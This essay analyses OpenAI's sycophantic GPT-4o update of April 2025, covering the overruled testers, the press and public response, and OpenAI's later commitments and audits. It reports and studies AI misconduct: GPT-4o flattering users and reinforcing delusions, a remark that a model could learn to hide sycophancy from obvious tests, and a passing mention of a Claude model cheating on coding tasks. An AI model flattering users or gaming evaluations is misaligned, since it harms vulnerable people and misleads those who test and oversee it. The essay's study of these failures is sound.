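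OpenAI had some reason to launch the update despite the testers' worry. People who work on a chatbot's personality probably find something slightly off in most new versions, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. OpenAI also did not say how often the testers had objected to updates that turned out fine. But it was wrong to weigh the good results against the testers' worry as if they were all evidence about the same question. The offline tests didn't measure sycophancy, so good scores on them were no reason to dismiss the worry. The users' approval was, if anything, a reason to take it more seriously, because users may like being flattered.

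An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 updates have a serious flattery problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 of those and 190 of the 1,900 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 24% chance of being flattering (60 out of 250). Suppose also that trial users clearly prefer the new version in 80% of the flattering cases, because people like flattery, but in only half of the sound ones. Among the updates that make testers uneasy and that users clearly prefer, 48 are flattering and 95 are sound, so the chance rises to 34% (48 out of 143).

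The argument depends on knowing that users like flattery. OpenAI had reason to suspect this, since by its own account staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But it had not made the testers' judgment grounds for stopping a launch, and promised to do so only afterwards.

### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account, after the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. By this account, engineers built many candidates for the April update from slightly different recipes, narrowed them to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

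Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure, and a company that needs more users has a commercial reason to care about it. OpenAI did not mention daily return in either of its posts, only "usage patterns". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

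That is often true, but OpenAI had recent evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. Its safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The findings went online in March 2025, a month before the launch, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. They don't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more, and some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Still, the findings gave the company a reason to ask who was coming back to HH every day and why.

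OpenAI had a longer history of relying on users' reactions, according to the Wall Street Journal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that training on user feedback had significantly raised engagement on the company's internal dashboards. A page of notes by ziyunli, under the same title, quotes more of the article. According to these passages, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between paired answers. Early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked the model so much that engineers kept using these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make it unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had already trusted users over its own tests once, and the resulting model was popular.

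After the A/B test, HH still had to pass the vibe check, according to the Times. OpenAI had listed the vibe check first, though perhaps not in chronological order. If the Times is right, the testers were objecting to a candidate that users had already preferred, which would have made their case harder to argue.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. One member told the Times that HH had felt off to the team, because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated users too much. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But in the final decision, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, "performance metrics won out over vibes". OpenAI later withdrew HH and went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic.

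Some retellings go further than the Times's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team "warned against the release". The Times reporters describe a complaint about how HH behaved, but they don't report that anyone on the team asked OpenAI to cancel the launch.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", which seems to conflict with the existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy, but both could be true. The statement might mean that nobody had put sycophancy on the list of things for testers to look for. Or testers may have complained about gushing language, and whoever summarised their comments for the launch decision may have filed those complaints under tone and style. The channel could also have been separate from the formal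 test, as one of the discussions about sycophancy that OpenAI did acknowledge.

The Times's evidence is also limited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't quote any messages from the channel or say what day it opened, although their narrative places it before the launch. By the time the employees gave their accounts, everyone had been calling the problem sycophancy for several months, so they may have remembered using the word earlier than they did.

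So OpenAI's sentence may be literally accurate, but it understates what the employees remember. "Slightly off" suggests a hunch that nobody could put into words. Excessive validation is a specific complaint, and a manager could have checked it in an afternoon by trying a few dozen prompts on the old and new versions. If the testers had only a hunch, OpenAI's main failure was that it couldn't measure what they sensed, but if they had already identified the fault, the failure was more one of judgment, which better tests alone would not fix. Dated messages from the channel and notes from the launch decision would largely settle which it was.

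### Could OpenAI have tested for it?

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company could easily have tested for sycophancy. In an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he estimated that checking for it would take less than $10 of computing power. Shortly before the rollback, he had pointed out to Goldman that the Model Spec had "an entire section" on sycophancy.

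Tests for sycophancy already existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none of its own three years later. Outsiders could run such tests on OpenAI's models, as one did with an Anthropic test in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. In a sample question, a simulated user whose views are already clear asks whether most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches those views. Sharma and colleagues released more realistic test sets in 2023, after finding that assistants from OpenAI and other companies wrongly admitted to mistakes, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors.

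Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI said it was working on sycophancy tests and needed to move faster. This more or less concedes Adler's point that the company could have built a test sooner but had put other things first.

It is less clear whether an existing test would have stopped HH. Adler himself raised this doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (May 8, 2025), where he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" but then asked what they would have shown. A multiple-choice test of opinions about research is weak evidence of whether a model will encourage someone to stop taking their medication. Since other chatbots were sycophantic too, OpenAI would also have needed to decide how much sycophancy was too much. The obvious approach would have been to compare HH with GG, the version already in use, but GG was also sycophantic, so HH might have looked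 only somewhat worse.

Cheng and colleagues later ran tests that were closer to what went wrong. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On a second set of 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. Another language model graded the responses, so a developer could rerun the tests on every candidate model. OpenAI could have run similar tests with the technology it had in April 2025.

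Even a good test can lose its value once a developer starts training models to pass it. Adler told Goldman that a company trying to teach a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Such a model would do well on any test with obvious examples, and OpenAI would again depend on its testers to notice that something felt off.

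## How was the admission received in its first weeks?

By May 2, when OpenAI published its longer explanation, people had been complaining about ChatGPT's flattery for a week, and most users had been back on the older model for about three days. Much of the anger that spring was therefore about the update and came before OpenAI had explained anything. The explanations themselves were fairly well received. The second was received far better than the first, though it also gave people more to criticize.

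### Anger at the update

*The dangers of sycophancy*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI briefing, called the launch "extremely irresponsible" for a product with so many users. It expressed particular concern about how the model had responded to people who seemed to be having psychotic episodes.

Well-known people in the industry were alarmed too. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), Shear warned that a model tuned to please people can't disagree with them even when they need it to, and that other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reposted warnings about psychological manipulation. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said he was getting at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his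 inbox each day as usual, though he called this purely anecdotal.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, attributed the uproar more to GPT-4o's clumsiness than to its sycophancy. He wrote that people had noticed because the model was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and he expected later models to be much better at it.

### The first post

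Altman promised on Sunday, April 27, that OpenAI would "at some point" share what it had learned, Fortune reported. OpenAI published its first post two days later. It was under some pressure to publish something, since Willison had already heard from several journalists looking to write about the problem. Willison found the post thin. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was harsher, saying it contained little that outsiders didn't already know and suggesting that OpenAI had learned little from the incident.

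In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user objected to the post's account of the company's motives. The user quoted OpenAI's statement that it had been trying to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, and replied, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." The user argued that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people so that they would talk longer, come to depend on it and eventually pay. The user also called the release "digital snake oil" and said OpenAI should restructure how it evaluates models instead of apologising for getting caught.

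The user offered no evidence about OpenAI's intentions, and the complaint had one like, so it can't show what users in general thought. But the request for better evaluation was sensible, and OpenAI promised something similar three days later.

Transformer was more hopeful. Its author was dismayed that the update had gone out "without anyone realizing the problems", but took some comfort from OpenAI's promises to let more users test models before launch and to expand its evaluations. OpenAI's second post contradicted the claim that nobody had noticed, revealing that some testers had sensed a problem.

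### Jang's question session

Between the two posts, and within hours of the rollback according to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions from the public on Reddit. Jang said the flattery was unintentional and blamed short-term feedback, as OpenAI had in its first post. She also said that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on training.

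In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, she wrote that OpenAI was trying to find a default personality that "might be palatable for all users". She acknowledged that this was "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". The company was also working on ready-made personalities, which she thought people would find easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits". Some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled version, especially for brainstorming, while others cringed at it.

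Jang also said that OpenAI was building new metrics to measure sycophancy more precisely. That sounded like a refinement of existing work, but OpenAI admitted on May 2 that it had had no launch tests for sycophancy. Neither VentureBeat nor TechRadar reports her saying anything about the testers' unease, although the testers worked in her area.

Her most quoted remark, that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance", is hard to interpret from the press accounts. In VentureBeat's first article, she seems to be talking about an older problem, in which efforts to reduce made-up facts had produced models that hedged compulsively. Two days later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) connected the remark to OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. Georgetown Law repeated this version in its brief that summer. Only this version would make the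 remark an admission about the April update, so it is safer not to count it as one.

### The second post

Willison was "delighted" with the May 2 post and recommended spending time with it. It reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", though for a bug in an AI's personality. He called OpenAI's new precautions sensible and thought the most significant was that ChatGPT would apparently get proper release notes at last.

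The comparison is to the accounts that software companies' engineers often publish after a website goes down. These explain what failed, when the engineers noticed, why their safeguards didn't catch it and what they will change. A good one treats the failure as a fault in the system rather than blaming an employee. The analyst firm Constellation Research independently made the same comparison that day. The firm wrote in *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) that OpenAI had "botched the reward signals" but deserved credit for its transparency.

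Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, thought that OpenAI had "handled the response very well". He expected people to keep citing the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading AI company decides whether to release a model. He also credited OpenAI with having already published the Model Spec, which showed the public that the company had not wanted a sycophantic model. He argued that a similar document saying that Google wanted accuracy would have helped the company when its Gemini model was criticized for forcing diversity into historical answers.

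Former employees were also appreciative. Lowe said that because he had been criticising OpenAI over the episode, he also wanted to say he was glad it had shared more. Adler singled out the admission that there had been no launch tests for sycophancy and wrote, "I respect and appreciate the decision to say this clearly." He hoped that OpenAI would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. Andrew Mayne, another former member of the technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by Franzen that "These models are weird" and gave an example of how easily small choices can go wrong. A colleague had once wanted to replace the word "polite" with "helpful" in an example prompt, and Mayne had shown that the change made the model so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns.

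None of them thought the failure was excusable. But Adler thanked OpenAI for the plainest admission in the post, which the company could have left out or worded vaguely.

### Thanks for the disclosure, alarm at the process

Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI too, and said that the information and the promised changes were "far better than nothing". But most of his response was about how bad the disclosed process looked. He was stunned that serious doubts about a model's behaviour could not previously block a launch. He thought that if testers say something feels off, the company has to find out why before it even considers launching, and he would have given the testers something like a veto. He acknowledged that OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals was a form of this.

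He also had more specific objections. OpenAI was adding a test for sycophancy, but he asked about the next fault that nobody had written a test for, and suggested that staff list the ways a model might soon misbehave. He pointed out that OpenAI's proposed "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model early, would still expose real people to the model, so it should meet the same standard as a general release. He also noticed that ChatGPT was still occasionally asking him whether he liked its personality.

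John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought OpenAI still hadn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether this was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". He also had in mind a Claude model from Anthropic that had been cheating on coding tasks. He thought both companies might be taking all reasonable steps, which he considered the bad news, or they might be being idiots. More care should fix the problem if the companies were careless, but if they were already careful, the problem comes from how developers train models, and other companies should expect it too.

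Mowshowitz replied that the post did settle part of this. OpenAI had not tested for one of the most likely faults and had then overruled the people who noticed something, and he called the launch process close to a five-alarm fire on that basis. He agreed that much less was known about how the training had gone wrong. He seems right to separate the two questions. OpenAI's post included neither the severity of the failure nor a cause confirmed by engineers, both of which are normally in an outage report.

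### Was the remedy excessive?

OpenAI arguably promised too much when it committed to six changes to its process after a fault that it removed within about five days. Users spotted the problem almost at once, and restoring the old version took a day. A company that can reverse its mistakes that quickly may do better to release updates freely and watch what happens than to delay every improvement while staff argue over its tone. Lambert was sympathetic to this side of the problem. He estimated that a developer checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a launch, and found it in some ways "impressive that things like this don't happen more often". He also wondered whether the withdrawn version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only at personal reflection and debate.

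But five days is a long time with 500 million weekly users. If OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% also held in April, about 350,000 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. A quick reversal also depends on someone noticing the problem. Harlan Stewart had remarked on how clumsy the flattery was. A model that praised people a little more subtly might not have produced any funny screenshots, and OpenAI might have left it in place. The New York Times later reported that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that version had been out for almost a month without a comparable outcry.

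### Suspicion about motives

Lambert said that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and had withdrawn it only because of the reaction. He disagreed, and called the flattery a simple error of training and evaluation. He had talked to leading people who shape models' behaviour at several companies, and said that increasing user retention wasn't "remotely on their radar".

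This is hard to accept as it stands, at least for OpenAI, because the Times reported in November 2025 that how often people came back had become an important measure there by April. The reporting doesn't prove the suspicious view either, since a company that picks the version people return to most can end up with a flattering model without anyone having asked for one. But none of this was public in May 2025, and readers who already distrusted OpenAI had no particular reason to change their minds.

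### What the headlines led with

Early headlines were mostly about the chatbot. The BBC's included the word "dangerously", and *OpenAI pulls ‘annoying’ and ‘sycophantic’ ChatGPT version*, by Stewart, Linford and Ronald at CNN, took its adjectives from Altman. Anna Stewart also asked the restored ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that no evidence supported this for any human, but offered to explore the idea as a metaphor. Goldman, writing in Fortune on May 1, took the story as a sign of a wider problem. According to the headline, experts saw "no easy fix" for chatbots that are too eager to please.

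After May 2, some outlets turned to the company's conduct. The change is easiest to see at the two that covered both posts:

| Outlet | Headline after the first post | Headline after the second post |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge | "OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’" | "OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update" |
| VentureBeat | "OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong" | "OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o" |

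The Verge's first headline, on an article by Peters, used the description of the harm from OpenAI's post. Its second, on an article by Roth, led with the admission, and the line underneath mentioned the testers. VentureBeat mentioned the testers in its headline. Franzen called the decision to overrule them the post's most striking admission and asked, "Why even have expert testers" if the company won't give their judgment more weight than the crowd's. He put the question to Altman on X but had no reply when he published.

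Futurism's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, by Tangermann, led with the flattery, while The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* led with the lessons. Constellation Research reported in its headline only that OpenAI had delivered a postmortem. Of these five headlines on the second post, only VentureBeat's led with the overruled testers. Five headlines are too few to characterise the press, but they show that a fuller confession didn't automatically produce harsher coverage.

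The articles were sometimes blunter than the post. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI had admitted to "ignoring expert testers", but OpenAI said it had considered the testers' doubts and overruled them. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's memory had made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had been much more guarded about this. Tangermann was shrewder about the post's closing passage. There, OpenAI said it had to take more care because so many people now depended on ChatGPT for personal advice. He thought the company was presenting itself as "a victim of its own success".

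### What the Reddit data can show

It is much harder to say whether any of this affected ordinary users. Two large studies of Reddit posts cover the period, but neither isolates the effect of the postmortem.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It grouped the posts by subject and tracked how common each was over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released the first GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper treats the April 2025 rollback mainly as the moment when public attention began.

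Their charts would in any case be a poor guide to reactions to the two posts, because they average each subject's frequency over 30 days. The averages for April 29 and May 2 share 27 of those days, so they would barely show a change of mood between the first post and the second.

The study helps in judging OpenAI's May 2 statement that fewer people had been turning to ChatGPT for very personal advice a year earlier. The Reddit data fit that timing well. But when Dai and colleagues ran a monitoring method through the old posts in chronological order, it detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024. OpenAI could therefore have noticed the change from public posts alone about six months before the update.

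Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied feelings towards AI companies more directly. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums and used a language model to classify those that mentioned a single chatbot or company as positive, neutral or negative. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the positive share hardly changed. Anthropic's negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025.

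The trend in the OpenAI figures covers the whole three years and averages only about 0.12 percentage points a week, so it is weak evidence of a loss of trust after April 2025. The researchers also looked for sudden shifts around the launch of new models, which they identified by name. The April update had no name of its own (Lambert wished that OpenAI would give it one), so a post complaining about it would count as a post about GPT-4o.

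Both studies did find a strong reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after the admission. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points around the launch. Dai and colleagues found that 27% of posts on the ChatGPT forum in the first week expressed frustration with a model version, anger at losing GPT-4o or distress about missing conversations. At least three in ten of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment.

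Reddit users are younger, more male and more educated than the general population, and people tend to post when they are excited or angry. Neither study measures subscriptions. Dai and colleagues mention that ChatGPT's user numbers were still growing, but a company can keep growing while some of its customers lose trust in it.

Even with daily figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the rollback. OpenAI published the first post on the day free users got the old model back, so either could have improved users' mood. By the second post, the flattering version was gone and complaints about it would probably have been declining anyway. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, researchers would have to show the post to only some of several similar groups of users, then ask all of them about OpenAI.

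## Did OpenAI keep its promises, and did they work?

In its May 2 post, OpenAI made six commitments about how it would review, test and announce new versions of ChatGPT's models. It has since done much of what it promised on testing, and by 2026 it was publishing far more about small updates than before. The promises about internal judgment are harder to check. Sycophancy fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, but some users wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days.

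| Commitment | Record up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat bad behaviour, including a bad personality, as launch-blocking | Partly kept. OpenAI described a blocking alignment test in September 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether flattery alone would stop a launch |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches | Unclear, and the promise covered only "some cases" |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | Outsiders can't tell |
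| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept, with results from August 2025 onwards |
| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept. OpenAI was measuring sycophancy by August 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Poor start in August 2025, much better by August 2026 |

### Blocking a launch over behaviour

The first commitment addressed the central mistake of April, when OpenAI gave good test results more weight than its testers' unease. The company promised to hold back a launch when "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" showed problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if trial users liked the model.

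The best evidence that OpenAI acted on this comes from 2026. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model that September, OpenAI listed "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a bad result can keep even OpenAI's own staff from using the model. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that behaviour can now block a launch. But OpenAI introduced the process for a model that can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step, and a company could be strict about that risk while still releasing a mildly sycophantic chatbot.

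If OpenAI held back an update because it flattered users, they would keep the old version and probably never hear about it. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't count against the company, though a run of uneventful updates is only weak evidence that it is keeping its promises. OpenAI could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing the sycophancy score at which it stops a launch.

The promise about hands-on testing is harder still to check, because it concerns how managers weigh that testing against other evidence in internal meetings. The public knows how they did so in April 2025 only because OpenAI, and later its employees, described that decision. OpenAI also said it planned to use an alpha phase "in some cases", so a single small trial with volunteers would have kept that promise.

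### The version that came back

The model OpenAI had just restored to ChatGPT had a problem of its own, but none of the commitments clearly required OpenAI to test that model, because they were about new launches and updates, not rollbacks.

On May 2, OpenAI described the restored model as "an earlier version of GPT‑4o with more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was the late-March version, known internally as GG, one of the updates that Altman had complained about. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably more balanced than HH, the version OpenAI had withdrawn, but OpenAI did not tell users that GG flattered people too, or that it had kept GG for its other abilities.

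GPT-4o remained the default model until August 7, about 100 days after the rollback, whereas HH had lasted about five. Over that period, it could have done as much total harm as HH with only a twentieth of the harm per day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during 2025 the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. The reporters did not sort the cases by model version, and the conversations did not necessarily cause the crises. Still, the cases make it hard to conclude that the problem ended with the rollback.

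Adler's question of May 8, whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed", was therefore fair. Outsiders can no longer answer it by testing GG, comparing it with HH, or comparing either with later versions. In March 2025 OpenAI made the new version available to software developers under the label chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model, which is a copy that does not change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI removed that label in February 2026, and the newest dated model of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024.

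### Sycophancy scores from GPT-5 onwards

OpenAI admitted in May that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal sycophancy, but by August it had such a signal. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported "significant advances" in "minimizing sycophancy". Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the change for gpt-5-main, one of the two main models in the GPT-5 system. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users, a result labeled "preliminary".

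This is the clearest case of OpenAI keeping a promise. It was now using a trial on real users to measure sycophancy as well as whether they liked the model. Because the Model Spec forbids sycophancy, the measurement also partly met OpenAI's promise to test whether its models follow that document.

The two figures are relative, though, so they don't show how much sycophancy was left. If 10% of answers had been sycophantic before, a fall of 69% would leave 3.1%, and someone who gets 20 answers a day would still get about four sycophantic ones a week. If the starting figure had been 30%, the same person would get about 13. The result also depends on where OpenAI drew the line between flattery and ordinary encouragement.

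A lower average is also weak evidence about people in crisis, who are a tiny share of users. OpenAI's work on them came later. When it launched GPT-5, it said it was still trying to establish better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, reports a 65% to 80% reduction in answers that fell short of the company's standards.

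That is a large improvement, but a fall of 65% to 80% also means that the version OpenAI launched in August, three months after making its promises, had been giving between nearly three and five poor answers for every one the newer model gave. The addendum also introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance, which in May had been a research topic outside the launch process. OpenAI published results almost six months after that admission.

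In early 2026, OpenAI piloted a check of a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking using real conversations. The company took recent conversations between users and an earlier model and removed identifying details. It then deleted the last answer in each, had the new model write a replacement, and used software to label what the new answers did. Such a sample could include a user who says they have stopped taking their medication, even if no tester had thought of that case.

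OpenAI mentioned that the method is limited because usage changes over time and the company can't always reconstruct a conversation faithfully. Replacing only the last answer also hides how a model can gradually steer a user over many turns, because the earlier model wrote all the previous answers. And the software finds only the behaviours it is set up to look for, so OpenAI would have to include flattery among them.

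By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing several tests indirectly related to sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental health conversations with simulated users who pressure the model, and tests of whether it deceives people about its coding work or a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, include the same kind of simulated conversations and another test, MentalHealthBench. No heading in the three publications' chapters on health or hallucinations mentions sycophancy, and no heading in the Astra card's alignment chapter does either. OpenAI may count flattery as part of one of the other tests.

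Concentrating on distress makes sense because flattery can do the most damage there. But a model could do well on every mental health test and still tell someone who isn't in distress that their dull short story or bad business plan is brilliant. A score from a simulated crisis also can't be compared with a 69% fall in an A/B test. These results therefore don't show whether GPT-6 flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did.

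### An outside audit

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent check. It reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, starting from one of 14 openings on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and amateur scientific theories. Two research assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones: sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing a delusion.

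For half of the conversations, the assistants copied every message by hand into ChatGPT. For the rest, the researchers used OpenAI's API, which lets software send text to a model directly. Most researchers test models through an API because it is faster and cheaper, but ordinary users never see it.

In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o behaved badly about three times as much as GPT-5. That is close to the fall of 69% to 75% that OpenAI reported, which leaves between a quarter and a third of the original amount. The two measurements covered different behaviour in different conversations, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that OpenAI's improvement was real.

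GPT-5 still produced nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. In one conversation, the simulated user kept sending messages while claiming to have called a crisis line, then to be in an ambulance, then to be at the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it. GPT-4o's failures could be worse. When the simulated user suspected a vaccine conspiracy, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake internal response denying everything.

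GPT-4o suggested getting help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more and more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for someone who is getting worse. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked on a comparison of the two models in October 2025, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But she told the Times that it could not pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. The audit can't settle that disagreement, because its twenty-turn conversations are short compared with those of people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every day.

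GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help only about one-fortieth as often. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that API tests are a poor guide to what users experience. One possible cause of the gap is a safety measure OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025, which let ChatGPT pass sensitive conversations to a model other than the one the user had selected. Some answers recorded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from a safer model. If so, the measure was helping, and the audit understates how badly GPT-4o behaved on its own.

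In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 through the API showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these 14 openings. In early October, under the same name, it showed the reverse. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a warning that a test result may not apply to the model people are using a few weeks later. The dates fit OpenAI's update of October 3, which may explain the reversal. The August result also suggests that GPT-5, which OpenAI had measured as much less sycophantic among its users in general, was still doing badly with people who had delusions.

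The audit is small, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two human graders often disagreed about individual behaviours (their scores correlated at 0.41), though the main findings held with either grader's scores. The researchers also used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of ChatGPT's memory. The evidence on ordinary flattery is more anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports that some users find it as bad as ever, though the writer found otherwise in five tests.

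### Notice of updates

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce every update to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations. The first big test of that promise was the launch of GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI announced the new model, but it removed GPT-4o from most accounts the same day without warning. The promise covered only updates, so OpenAI didn't strictly break it by withdrawing a model, though people who relied on GPT-4o for work or in their free time were unlikely to see the distinction.

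The September change went only a little better. OpenAI said early that month that it would redirect some sensitive conversations. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat, according to Wu. This was a noticeable change for users who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o.

By 2026 OpenAI was doing more than it had promised. In August it published a safety report for an incremental update to GPT-5.6. It ran the safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because that is how most people use the model. The report also included separate tests for teenagers for the first time. The October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna had its own report, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, begins with a change log. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set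 out how the company would disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and OpenAI published six reports of such behaviour with it.

### The protest over GPT-4o

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some did both. People in the first group gave the model names and mourned it. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional in the second group called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

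Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grief into a public campaign. Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights and consent 27.7% of the time, against 14.9% for other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those. The percentages make the link look more surprising than it is, because complaining of being forced is already close to talking about rights. The figures also don't show what the protesters would have done if OpenAI had given them a few months' notice.

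Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the way it talked or the quality of its answers, and another 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only about 2% of all the posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

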